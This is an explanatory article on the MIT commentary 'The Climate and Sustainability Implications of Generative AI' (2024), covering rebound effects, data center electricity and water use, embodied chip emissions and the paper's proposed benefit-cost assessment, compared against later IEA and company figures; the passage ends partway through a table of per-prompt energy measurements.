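# The MIT paper "The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI" (2024)

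## Who wrote the paper and why it says efficiency is not enough

*The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* is a commentary on the environmental harm caused by generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Noman Bashir, Priya Donti and six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it on 27 March 2024. They argue that the technology is growing without a proper account of this harm, and that more efficient computing will not fix the problem. They propose weighing the benefits of each use against its harms.

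In the fall of 2023, through a university-wide call, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, and its provost, Cynthia Barnhart, gave research teams seed money to write about how generative AI affects society. The first round of funding paid for 27 papers, and the one by Bashir and colleagues was among them, according to MIT's *Considering the Environmental Impacts of Generative AI to Spark Responsible Development* (2024). It appeared as a preprint through the MIT Press. Its authors call it "our commentary", and its numbers come from other people's studies rather than new measurements.

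The paper's warning about efficiency comes partly from people who work on efficiency. Vivienne Sze designs energy-efficient chips, Christina Delimitrou studies the systems that run data centers, and James Cuff came from MIT's office of research computing. Bashir and Sydney Sroka worked for the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium, where Bashir led the work on data and computing. Elsa Olivetti, a materials scientist, also belonged to the consortium. Marija Ilic and Donti work on electric power. Donti develops machine-learning methods for operating grids that carry a lot of wind and solar power, and co-founded Climate Change AI, a non-profit that promotes the use of machine learning against climate change.

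A data center's capacity, in megawatts (MW), is the most power it can draw at one moment. Its consumption, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the electricity it uses over a period, usually a year. A 100 MW center running at full capacity all year would consume about 0.88 TWh. Operational impact is the energy, water and emissions involved in running hardware, while embodied impact is the energy, water, materials and emissions involved in making the hardware and the buildings. Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal.

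### Four drivers of growth

Bashir and colleagues trace the growth of generative AI to four causes, one of which is that people expect a great deal from it. A text box that answers any question within seconds makes the benefits look obvious, so companies invest, although many applications may never deliver them. In the paper's worst case, these expected benefits become an argument against regulation, even where the gain is minor next to the environmental damage.

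A few companies also hold most of the computing power. Models have tended to improve with more computing, so the companies that can afford the most hardware have a reason to buy still more. According to the paper, Amazon and Google each bought 50,000 of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) in the third quarter of 2023, while Microsoft and Meta bought 150,000 each. The same companies own the large datasets and attract the specialists. The paper acknowledges that this concentration has an upside, since a few large operators can run efficiently and are easier to audit.

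Regulation had fallen behind. In early 2024 the European Union's AI Act called for AI systems' emissions to be counted but set no explicit limit on them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international framework for emissions reporting, suited the technology sector so poorly that companies substantially underreported their emissions. Regulators paid even less attention to water use.

Efficiency is the surprising entry on the list because engineers usually offer it as the solution. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, let developers build models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) while computing costs rose more slowly than model size. "Mixture-of-experts" designs, which activate only part of a model for each input, then made it possible to reach trillions. On this account, the savings made much more computing affordable rather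 than reducing the amount already being done.

### What engineers can do, and how it works

The paper sorts current efforts at greener computing into three kinds. Better chips perform more calculations per unit of electricity, often because they are designed for the arithmetic that AI needs. Leaner algorithms reach the same result with fewer calculations. Fine-tuning, for instance, adapts an existing model to a new task, which avoids training another from scratch. Workload shifting moves a computation to a time or place with cleaner power, such as a windier hour or a region with less coal on the grid. The computation uses about as much electricity but causes fewer emissions.

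*Responding to the climate impact of generative AI*, an MIT News article of 30 September 2025 (Zewe, 2025), gives newer examples from interviews with other MIT researchers. Vijay Gadepally of MIT Lincoln Laboratory described turning GPUs down to use about three-tenths of the energy, with little effect on the models' performance. His group also found that about half the electricity for training a model goes into the last 2 or 3 percentage points of accuracy. A shop's recommendation system may not need that extra accuracy, so engineers could stop its training early. The group also built a tool that avoided about 80 percent of the computing wasted by running perhaps a thousand simulations to pick the best two or three models.

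Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, told Zewe that the computation a GPU can do per joule improves by 50 to 60 percent a year, and that the efficiency gains from better model designs double every eight or nine months. If the two multiply, the energy needed for a fixed task falls by roughly three quarters each year. Thompson uses the word "negaflop" for a calculation that nobody needs to perform any more. Others at MIT work on splitting jobs so that part of the work waits for solar or wind power, storing renewable energy at the data center, and using planning software called GenX to choose a location with low environmental impact. Gadepally added that discussions of AI's carbon footprint often leave out embodied carbon, such as the emissions from the steel and concrete in the building.

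Bashir and colleagues treat all three kinds of improvement as one "siloed focus on efficiency" that leads to more adoption, which seems too sweeping. A better chip or a leaner model makes each answer cheaper, so people ask more questions. Shifting a job to an hour with cleaner electricity cuts emissions but doesn't necessarily lower the bill, so it encourages less extra use. It can still encourage some, since electricity is often cheap when there is a lot of wind and sun.

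### The rebound argument, step by step

The argument starts from an identity:

total energy = amount of use × energy per use

If energy per use halves and people use the system exactly as before, total energy halves. If they use it more, part of the saving disappears, and economists call that part the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a service consumes 100 units of energy and an improvement halves the energy per use, so that the expected saving is 50.

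| Amount of use afterwards | Total energy | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Up by half | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| Doubled | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Tripled | 150 | −50 | 200% |

A rebound effect above 100 percent, where the efficiency improvement raises total consumption, is called the Jevons paradox. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, an economist who observed in 1865 that Britain had burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

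Rebound is usually smaller than that. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy becomes 5 percent more energy-efficient. Rebound cancels 30 percent of the savings in the short run and 50 percent in the long run, so energy use still falls, but by 3.5 percent and 2.5 percent respectively instead of 5 percent.

Bashir and colleagues make two claims about efficiency. The more modest is that efficiency gains "remain critical" but cannot solve the problem alone, especially while demand is far from saturated (a third of the world's population was still offline when they wrote). The bolder claim is that efficiency has not lowered generative AI's overall energy use, because of rebound effects and the Jevons paradox, and that a narrow focus on it can make matters worse. For this causal claim they cite two works, from 2018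 and 2020, both published before ChatGPT was released.

The paper's data center example shows how hard the bolder claim is to establish. The paper reports that capacity grew sixfold from 2010 to 2018, while energy consumption grew 6 percent, from 194 to 204 TWh. Energy use per unit of capacity therefore fell by about 82 percent (1.06 / 6 ≈ 0.18).

"Capacity" is a misleading word for what grew. The figures come from an article in *Science* by Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and three others. In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, Koomey (2020) explains that the sixfold rise refers to compute instances, which are virtual machines that can share a physical server. They measure computing output, not electrical power. Their number reached 6.5 times its 2010 level, while the number of physical servers grew by only 30 percent. Koomey puts electricity consumption in 2018 at 205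 TWh and the fall in energy per instance at around 20 percent a year, which compounds to about 83 percent over eight years. The MIT paper's arithmetic therefore holds if "capacity" means computing output.

The size of the rebound depends on how much computing people would have used in 2018 without the efficiency gains, which nobody observed. The data are consistent with any rebound from zero to about 107 percent. If people would have used six times as much computing as in 2010 anyway, the rebound was zero, and efficiency saved about 960 TWh in 2018 alone. If use would have stayed at its 2010 level, the gains should have cut energy use by 82 percent. Energy use instead rose 6 percent, which makes the rebound about 107 percent, just above the 100 percent threshold for the Jevons paradox.

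### Energy per task fell in 2025 and electricity use rose

Efficiency and use have both increased much faster since the paper appeared, which makes this period a harder test of its argument. In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises countries on energy policy, reviewed the evidence in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. It found that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, a rate of improvement unprecedented in the history of energy. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume.

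But data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more. Global electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

If energy per task fell to a tenth and total energy rose by half, the identity above implies that use grew about fifteenfold, counted in tasks of the old kind. This estimate is rough, because AI-focused centers also train models and the tenfold figure describes individual tasks. Major providers reported three times as many active users over the year, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Part of it must come from people and programs making requests more often, and part from requests that take more energy. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length, or carrying out a task in many steps as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of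 times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Consumption rose despite a tenfold gain in efficiency, as Bashir and colleagues would lead one to expect. This confirms their modest claim about as well as a single year can, but it does not show that the gain caused the rise. In the same year, models became more capable, and five large technology companies raised their capital spending above 400 billion dollars. Some of the new use would surely have come even if energy per task had not fallen, and it would then have needed far more electricity. The IEA attributes AI's energy demand to a combination of improving efficiency, surging uptake and changing capabilities, without assigning a share to each.

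### Attempts to measure rebound in AI

Most writing on the subject argues that rebound in AI is likely. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) give the fullest account of how it could happen in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. In a direct rebound, a product sells more because it becomes cheaper. For example, NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although each generation of chips does more work per unit of energy. An indirect rebound affects a different product, as when people replace a working phone to get AI features. Economy-wide effects are broader and hard to estimate. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford were responding partly to a 2022 prediction by David Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI would "plateau, then shrink".

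Estimates covering many years now exist, at least for training. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the energy used to train each of 234 models in a database kept by the research organization Epoch AI, based on the chips' rated power and the hours of training. Between 2013 and 2025 the chips became exponentially more efficient, but the energy for training a model also grew exponentially, while energy per parameter stayed roughly constant. Developers seem to have used the gains to build larger models, which Morand and colleagues describe as a producer rebound. The carbon footprint of training still rose when the researchers simulated a 25 percent cut in the carbon intensity of electricity every year from 2019.

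The pattern is striking, but it is a correlation between two things that grew over the same decade, as did many others, including the money available for training. Morand and colleagues are mostly careful about this and call the result "consistent with rebound effect". Their estimates cover only the final training run of each model, not the earlier trial runs or any later use.

Economists have approached the question through the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price of AI follows its energy cost, a gain in efficiency raises total energy use only when the elasticity is greater than one. Below one, the extra purchases cancel only part of the saving. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers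 buy access to many models and pay by the token, a fragment of text. They compared providers that sell the same open-source model on the same day, which holds the quality of the model fixed, and found an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

Demirer and colleagues read their estimate as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. Taken alone, the estimate is just high enough to suggest one, but a provider that cuts its price wins many of its extra customers from rivals selling the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, probably below one. They leave the long run open because companies take time to decide where to use AI at all. Their data cover business purchases and exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

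They also found that customers used much of the fall in prices to buy better models, which may matter more for electricity use. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price buyers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Token counts miss this shift to better models. Because a token from a large model generally takes more energy than one from a small model, the elasticity of token use is not the same as that of electricity use.

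*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found that overall demand responded little to price. Many buyers stayed with expensive models they trusted. The exception was a group of very cheap, fast models, which developers built into so many products that total token use rose sharply. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher elasticity, above one, when the price is halved, but that result comes from a simulated market rather than from the behavior of real customers.

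Price data may also miss part of the effect, because many people pay nothing for the AI they use, and some never asked for it. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) attributes the effect to business incentives. Once a model is cheap to serve, companies build it into search engines, office software and devices because they profit from wider use. This growth depends on efficiency, but a study of how buyers respond to price day to day would not detect it. This is probably the best reply that defenders of the Jevons claim have to Demirer and colleagues, though it is still an argument about motives and does not estimate the size of the effect.

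The sceptics have some historical support. Forecasters also predicted runaway electricity use during the dot-com boom around 2000, and they were wrong, partly because they underestimated future gains in efficiency. Luccioni and colleagues accept this but deny that AI must follow the same path. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) takes a middle position on the energy used to run models. It argues that efficiency gains do not guarantee lower total energy use but can limit the increase, above all through smaller models and software that sends each request to the smallest model able to handle it.

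Koomey and Masanet, whose 2010–2018 figures Bashir and colleagues used, returned to the subject in February 2026. They think nobody can know in advance whether the long-term net effect of AI on the wider economy, which is less well understood, will be positive or negative (Koomey 2026, *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*). They want researchers to set up consistent test cases and measure energy use, costs and environmental effects before and after an organization adopts a new AI system.

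## Its claims about electricity, water and hardware, checked against later data

The paper supports its warning with figures for data centers under construction in North America and for data centers' electricity use worldwide. Both come from established sources, but neither separates generative AI from other computing. The worldwide total for 2022 also includes cryptocurrency, which makes growth since 2018 look much faster than it was. The paper gives almost no numbers on water and hardware, so any check of those claims has to start from its reasoning.

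### What doubled in 2023

Citing a report by the commercial real estate company JLL, Bashir and colleagues write that data center capacity under construction in North America rose from 2,688 MW at the end of 2022 to 5,341 MW a year later. JLL's press release (Steele, 2024, *JLL’s new North American Data Center Report shows strong data center demand*) puts the later figure at more than 5,300 MW. Almost 20 percent of that capacity was in secondary markets, where developers had gone in search of power and land.

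If all these data centers ran at full capacity all year, they would consume about 47 TWh. They would consume 23 TWh at 50 percent of capacity, the level assumed in slides that Elsa Olivetti presented in 2025 on the work of Bashir and colleagues.

Capacity under construction rises when developers start more projects or when each project takes longer to finish. Both probably happened in 2023. Steele reports record leasing of 4.3 gigawatts in the primary markets and long waits for power. The doubling in capacity under construction therefore doesn't mean that data centers were opening twice as fast. Developers weren't just speculating, though, since customers had already leased almost everything due to open in 2024.

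The paper treats the doubling as a sign of generative AI's expansion. JLL named AI as one cause, along with cloud computing and companies moving out of their own server rooms, but did not say how much each contributed. More direct evidence came in April 2026, when the IEA reported, from satellite tracking, that data centers designed specifically for AI had more than tripled in capacity in 18 months.

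### The 460 TWh include cryptocurrency

Bashir and colleagues write that data centers worldwide consumed 204 TWh of electricity in 2018 and that consumption "rose to 460 TWh in 2022". The second figure comes from the IEA's electricity forecast of early 2024, where it covers data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI together. Cryptocurrencies account for about 110 TWh of it. The paper mentions cryptocurrency as one of the uncertainties in the forecast for 2026, but not as part of the 2022 total.

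The IEA's wording makes the mistake easy to make. Its summary of the forecast, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, lists all three uses in one sentence, but two sentences later it gives the 460 TWh as the consumption of "data centres".

Without cryptocurrency, about 350 TWh remain, which is roughly consistent with other IEA figures. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (2024) estimates that data centers, excluding cryptocurrencies, used 1 to 1.3 percent of the world's electricity in 2022. Cryptocurrency's 110 TWh made up 0.4 percent, so 350 TWh would be about 1.3 percent, the top of that range. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, after five years of growth at 12 percent a year, which implies about 330 TWh in 2022.

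| Year | Data centers with cryptocurrency (TWh) | Data centers alone (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 204 |
| 2022 | 460 | about 350, by subtraction |
| 2024 | – | 415 |
| 2025 | – | 485 |
| 2026, base case forecast in early 2024 | just over 800 | about 640, by subtraction |
| 2030, projected in April 2026 | – | 950 |
| 2030, projected in November 2026 | – | about 1,000 |

Consumption grew by about 70 percent in four years (14 percent a year) on the corrected figures, compared with 125 percent (23 percent a year) on the paper's. That is still much faster than the 6 percent growth over the previous eight years, so the paper is right that the flat period had ended.

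Even the corrected comparison combines two estimates made by different people using different methods. Later in the paper, Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates for 2018 run from about 200 TWh to more than 900 TWh. They use the low end for their growth comparison and call it conservative, but a low starting point makes the later growth look larger. Estimates for 2022 still vary widely. According to the IEA, they put data centers' share of US electricity that year at anywhere from 1.3 to 4.5 percent, and the agency attributes the spread to a lack of reliable data in many countries.

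The timing is a bigger problem for the paper's argument, because almost all of the growth between 2018 and 2022 happened before generative AI had a mass audience. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Training the models used little electricity by comparison. Steele gives 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, about 0.0004 percent of 350 TWh. The rise to 2022 shows that efficiency gains were no longer keeping data center consumption flat, but something other than generative AI must have caused most of the rise.

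### How the forecast for 2026 turned out

For 2026, the paper again quotes the IEA's forecast, which has a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh and a base case of just over 800 TWh. This is a more careful account than the agency's own summary, which mentioned only that consumption could exceed 1,000 TWh. All of these totals include cryptocurrency, which accounts for about 160 TWh of the base case, leaving about 640 TWh for data centers.

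Data centers alone consumed 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. If their consumption grows by 17 percent again, as it did that year, it will reach about 570 TWh in 2026, roughly a tenth less than the base case. Adding back 110 to 160 TWh for cryptocurrency gives 680 to 730 TWh, in the lower half of the forecast range. The base case was therefore somewhat too high, but the total looks likely to fall within the range.

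Bashir and colleagues also warned that consumption understated demand, because companies were waiting for AI chips, electrical equipment and power. Later evidence supports this. By April 2026 the shortages had spread to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and the IEA expected that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The agency judged that such bottlenecks had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment.

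The 2025 figures also put an upper limit on the share of electricity used by AI-focused data centers. Total data center consumption rose by about 70 TWh, while consumption in AI-focused data centers rose by half. If other data centers didn't cut their use, the AI-focused ones used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or about 43 percent of the 2025 total. Generative AI's share remains unknown, because AI-focused data centers also run other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, and some generative AI runs in ordinary data centers.

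### Projections for 2030

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would consume 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, with AI-focused centers tripling their use. In November its *World Energy Outlook* raised the total to roughly 1,000 TWh under the Stated Policies Scenario, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The difference is only about 5 percent, and the later figure is a round number, so it would be a mistake to read much into the change.

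The scenario shows where existing policies would lead. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of an earlier edition, *World Energy Outlook 2024*, repeats the International Energy Agency's disclaimer that none of its scenarios is a forecast. The agency considers the outcome more uncertain after 2030, when new factories and power equipment may have relieved the shortages.

Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the November projection that data centers' emissions will rise by 70 percent while their electricity use doubles, which means emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15 percent. Natural gas would supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large data centers in the United States, and coal would supply nearly half for AI data centers in China. In the European Union, renewable sources would meet around 70 percent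 of data centers' needs.

One of the paper's strongest claims is that the world cannot build sustainably at the pace generative AI requires. The IEA's early 2024 forecast that low-emissions sources would cover all growth in the world's electricity demand through 2026 seems to contradict this, but it is hard to tell much from a world total about who gets the clean power, or when. Some American developers are building gas plants on site rather than continuing to wait for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because these plants must supply a variable load reliably, developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center needs.

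Data centers still account for a small share of global emissions. The IEA projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation. In *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*, the IEA also projects that electric vehicles, air conditioners and industry will each add more to electricity demand by 2030 than data centers will.

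The local effects are much larger because data centers cluster. They used over 20 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and more than 10 percent in at least five US states. An average data center draws 5 to 10 MW, but a large one draws 100 MW or more, as much as a steel mill with an electric arc furnace. Unlike data centers, steel mills are rarely built near each other. Dublin, Singapore and the Netherlands had all restricted new data centers by early 2024. At the local level, the paper's claim that generative AI will shift the pattern of electricity demand is better supported than its global totals are.

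### Water

Bashir and colleagues write that water consumption is correlated with electricity consumption throughout the life cycle, including manufacturing, and that regulators give water less attention than emissions. They don't say how much water is used. Their claim about regulators was fair. US law already required federal studies of data centers' water use, and Virginia was considering guidelines, but neither set a limit.

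The first point is only partly true, because data centers depend on water at their own sites, at power plants and at chip factories.

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water on site. More computing makes more heat, so within one building water use rises with electricity use. But one data center can use more electricity than another and still use less water. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, evaporate almost no water but usually need more electricity in hot weather. Operators can therefore use less water by using more electricity, or the reverse.

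Most coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and then cool the steam to condense it, and many evaporate water in the process. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water. The amount of water used to generate a kilowatt-hour therefore depends on the grid's energy sources, and a data center in a region with plenty of wind power can use more electricity than one elsewhere but account for less water use. Low-carbon power doesn't guarantee low water use, since nuclear plants need a lot of cooling.

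Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with extremely pure water between production steps. A company's share of that water use depends on how many chips it buys and how often it replaces them, not on how many hours it runs them.

Noman Bashir later cited a figure that isn't in the paper, two liters of cooling water for each kilowatt-hour that a data center consumes. This figure fits a data center that removes its heat by evaporating water. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Evaporating a liter of water at ordinary temperatures carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. Cooling towers also have to drain some water, because minerals build up in what remains. If a tower drains one liter for every three that evaporate, the total comes to two liters.

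Two liters per kilowatt-hour is therefore a realistic rate for a data center that cools entirely by evaporation, as long as the count includes the drained water. It is too high as an average for all data centers, because one that removes a quarter of its heat this way would need about half a liter, and one with dry coolers close to none. Multiplying two liters by the 485 TWh of 2025 gives 970 billion liters, but that total would be right only if every data center cooled entirely by evaporation. The rate also leaves out the water used at power plants and chip factories, so it can understate water use over the whole life cycle even when it overstates use at the site.

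The rate of water use is more useful for a single town. A 100 MW data center running at full capacity with evaporative cooling would need about 4.8 million liters of water a day, and whether that matters depends on the local supply.

Newer hardware makes the choice of cooling more important. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Air can no longer remove that much heat, so operators are turning to liquid cooling, which doesn't have to consume much water. The liquid circulates in a closed loop between the chips and the outside, and water loss depends on whether the heat leaves through an evaporative tower or a dry cooler.

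### Making the hardware against running it

Bashir and colleagues attribute most of computing's embodied impact to making chips, especially powerful processors and dense memory. A factory builds each chip in many layers, and each layer takes repeated rounds of coating, exposing, etching and rinsing. The machines need vacuum, heat and very clean air around the clock. Some of the gases used for etching also warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide if they escape. AI hardware needs large chips and a lot of memory, so making it has a larger impact than making an ordinary server.

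Manufacturing a phone tends to do more harm than running it, because the phone is idle most of the time and is replaced after a few years. A server runs day and night, so running it tends to do more harm than making it. The paper makes this distinction, then predicts that embodied emissions will make up a growing share of the total for both as hardware becomes more efficient, software improves and data centers switch to cleaner power. The two studies it cites for this prediction date from 2018 and 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

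The share follows from a short formula:

embodied share = embodied emissions ÷ (embodied emissions + power × hours × emissions per kilowatt-hour)

Olivetti's slides on the work of Bashir and colleagues list a GPU's power draw as up to 1,000 watts. Running constantly at 1,000 watts for five years, it would use 43,800 kilowatt-hours. The IEA's projection that emissions will double to 350 million tonnes implies about 175 million tonnes today, or roughly 360 grams per kilowatt-hour. Suppose, for illustration, that making the GPU and its share of the server and building emits one tonne.

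| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | Five years of running | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|
| 360 g (today's average) | 15.8 tonnes | 6% |
| 306 g (15 percent lower, as projected for 2030) | 13.4 tonnes | 7% |
| 36 g (a tenth of today's) | 1.6 tonnes | 39% |
| 23 g | 1 tonne | 50% |

On today's average electricity, the embodied emissions would have to reach almost 16 tonnes per GPU to equal the emissions from running it. For comparison, a chart in the same slides shows the carbon footprints of phones, tablets, notebooks and desktops on a scale that ends at one tonne. So most of a busy AI chip's carbon footprint very probably comes from running it, and the shift the paper predicts will be slow if the grid improves only as much as the IEA projects. On a very clean grid, the shift could already have happened. Chip factories may also switch to cleaner power, which would slow the shift further.

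Cleaner electricity is also the only one of the paper's three reasons for a rising embodied share that clearly applies to such a chip. Efficiency, in calculations per joule, doesn't appear in the formula. If a new GPU does twice as many calculations with the same 1,000 watts, and making it causes the same emissions, embodied and operational emissions per calculation both halve and the embodied share doesn't change. Better software has the same effect if the operator fills the freed time with other work. Efficiency gains raise the embodied share only if the chip draws less power or sits idle more often, and newer chips tend to draw more power.

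A shorter hardware life would raise the embodied share faster. Bashir and colleagues worry that specialized chips and uneven workloads will make companies replace hardware sooner. If the GPU in the example were replaced after two years instead of five, its embodied share would be 14 percent on today's average electricity.

Early replacement can still reduce total emissions, depending heavily on the grid. Suppose manufacturing a new GPU also emits one tonne, and the GPU does the old one's work at half the power. On today's average electricity, it saves about 1.6 tonnes a year and offsets its manufacturing emissions in under eight months. On electricity with a tenth of the emissions, this takes more than six years, and keeping the old chip may be better. The calculation assumes that the amount of work stays the same, which the rebound argument gives reason to doubt.

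All of this concerns carbon, but making chips also involves mining metals and handling toxic chemicals. Most of the damage from these happens before a chip reaches a data center, and running the data center on wind power can't undo it. Bashir and colleagues therefore want assessments to cover many kinds of environmental harm, not only energy and carbon. This recommendation doesn't depend on their forecast about the embodied share and is better supported than that forecast.

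## The proposed benefit–cost assessment and what it asks of companies and governments

Bashir and colleagues propose assessing generative AI one application at a time, comparing its benefits and harms with those of whatever people did before. Their method extends life cycle assessment to a product's effects on the people and industries that use it. In 2024, almost nobody outside the AI companies had the data to try it. Since 2025, some companies have published figures for single answers, which are enough to apply part of the method.

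### Three levels of impact

The computing level covers the mining, chip factories, buildings, electricity, cooling water and waste involved in running the AI. The immediate application level covers the effects of using the AI for a task. The system level covers the wider changes in the economy or society that follow. Bashir and colleagues took this division from a 2022 article in *Nature Climate Change* that Donti wrote with Lynn Kaack and four others.

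Suppose a generative model helps chemists find a better battery material, which is one of the paper's areas of application. At the computing level, the model uses electricity and hardware. At the application level, the chemists run fewer failed experiments and get a better battery. At the system level, cheap batteries could store wind and solar power and help it replace coal, but they could also lead people to buy more gadgets.

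Computing impacts are nearly all costs, while the other two levels can bring benefits, costs or both. Bashir and colleagues list several possible system-level costs, including keeping fossil-fuel plants open longer, encouraging people to consume more and spreading false information about the climate. These effects are the hardest to measure and may well be the largest. An assessment that counts only electricity use could therefore be wrong about whether the total effect is a benefit or a cost.

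### Scope, baseline and data

The assessment begins with a functional unit, the service being compared. A paper bag and a plastic bag, for instance, are comparable only if both carry the same groceries. For generative AI, the unit could be one answered query. The assessor then works out how much computing it takes to answer it with a particular model and hardware.

The assessor also has to decide what to include. Bashir and colleagues recommend covering a short period and revisiting the choice often, because the technology changes fast. They suggest starting with places where data already exist, and prefer narrow studies with consistent boundaries to global estimates.

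"The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI" calls determining what a new use of AI replaces "the most important aspect" of this kind of analysis. An AI-written summary that replaces an hour of work at a computer has a different net impact from a summary that nobody would otherwise have written, even if both take the same electricity to produce. The same reasoning applies to power supply. If a new data center leads a utility to build a gas plant, that plant's emissions matter more than the grid's average emissions.

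The second step is to describe the baseline, or how people did the task before generative AI. Assessors should separate what generative AI adds from what older kinds of machine learning could already do. They then build scenarios, which the paper describes inconsistently. In one passage scenarios compare several generative models, and in another they describe what would have happened without the new technology.

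Bashir and colleagues borrow some tests from voluntary carbon markets, which require a project's emission cuts to be additional, verifiable, immediate and durable. Cuts are "additional" if they would not have happened without the project. In the battery example, if chemists would have found the same material five years later without the model, only five years of better batteries count as the model's benefit.

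The third step is to collect data on training and inference (running the trained model to produce answers) separately. A company trains a model once, using a lot of energy, and then runs it perhaps billions of times, using little energy each time. Bashir and colleagues also want assessors to count the trial runs before the final training and the energy used to create and store data. According to studies they cite, general-purpose models may use at least twice as much energy as models built for one task, and generating content may use ten times as much energy per use as simpler tasks.

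### The search example

To illustrate the method, the paper compares an imaginary chatbot called SearchAId, running on GPUs, with a standard Google search on ordinary processors. The functional unit is the result of a single search. The costs can be written as a sum:

cost per answer = running cost + (training cost ÷ answers served) + share of hardware and buildings

The paper gives no numbers for the example. As a rough estimate, suppose SearchAId used 1,287 megawatt-hours in training, as GPT-3 did, and uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) per answer. The second figure comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Leaving hardware and buildings aside, the energy per answer, including training, depends heavily on how many answers the model gives before its owner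 retires it.

| Answers served | Training energy per answer | Training and running together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.29 Wh | 1.53 Wh |
| 10 billion | 0.13 Wh | 0.37 Wh |
| 100 billion | 0.01 Wh | 0.25 Wh |

After about 5.4 billion answers, running the model has used as much energy as training it. Newer models generally take more energy to train than GPT-3 did, which raises this number. A company that replaces its models quickly also spreads the training energy over fewer answers. The comparison should likewise include the energy used to build and update the search engine's index.

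Bashir and colleagues offer two ways to compare the systems. An assessor can give both the same number of queries, then compare their energy use and use experts or benchmark tests to evaluate the answers. Somebody still has to decide whether the better answers are worth the extra energy. Alternatively, the assessor can fix the quality and count how many queries each system needs to reach it, which allows a direct comparison of energy.

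The second method leads to a break-even rule. If one SearchAId answer uses as much energy as *k* ordinary searches, it saves energy only if it replaces more than *k* of them. If *k* is 4, a user who would have needed six searches saves the energy of two, while a user who would have needed one search uses the energy of three more. If the user has to prompt SearchAId twice, the threshold rises to eight. When a search engine shows an unrequested AI answer and the user clicks through the links as before, the answer replaces no searches and all of its energy is extra.

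The value of *k* is still uncertain. Elsworth and colleagues compare the energy used by a Gemini prompt with that used by nine seconds of television, but not with that used by an ordinary web search.

The result also depends on whether the comparison includes the user's own device. A laptop drawing 30 watts uses 0.24 Wh, the energy it took to run the answer, in about half a minute. If SearchAId saves its user a full minute at the screen, the laptop saves about twice that energy, but only if the user then closes it instead of spending the minute on something else.

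A single search is an awkward unit of assessment, given the paper's warning about rebound. SearchAId could pass the break-even test on every search it replaces and still raise total energy use if people ask it questions they would never have typed into a search engine. Bashir and colleagues include rebound among the system-level impacts, but an assessor who reports only the impact per answer will miss it.

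### What companies have measured

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, calculated that a prompt uses 0.24 Wh. They counted the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, the machines kept idle in case demand surges, and cooling and other overhead. Most earlier researchers used a narrower measurement. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centers, would have given 0.10 Wh.

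| Source | What the figure covers | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT prompt, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | – | 0.3 mL |
| Mistral | 400-token answer from Le Chat | – | 1.14 g | 45 mL |

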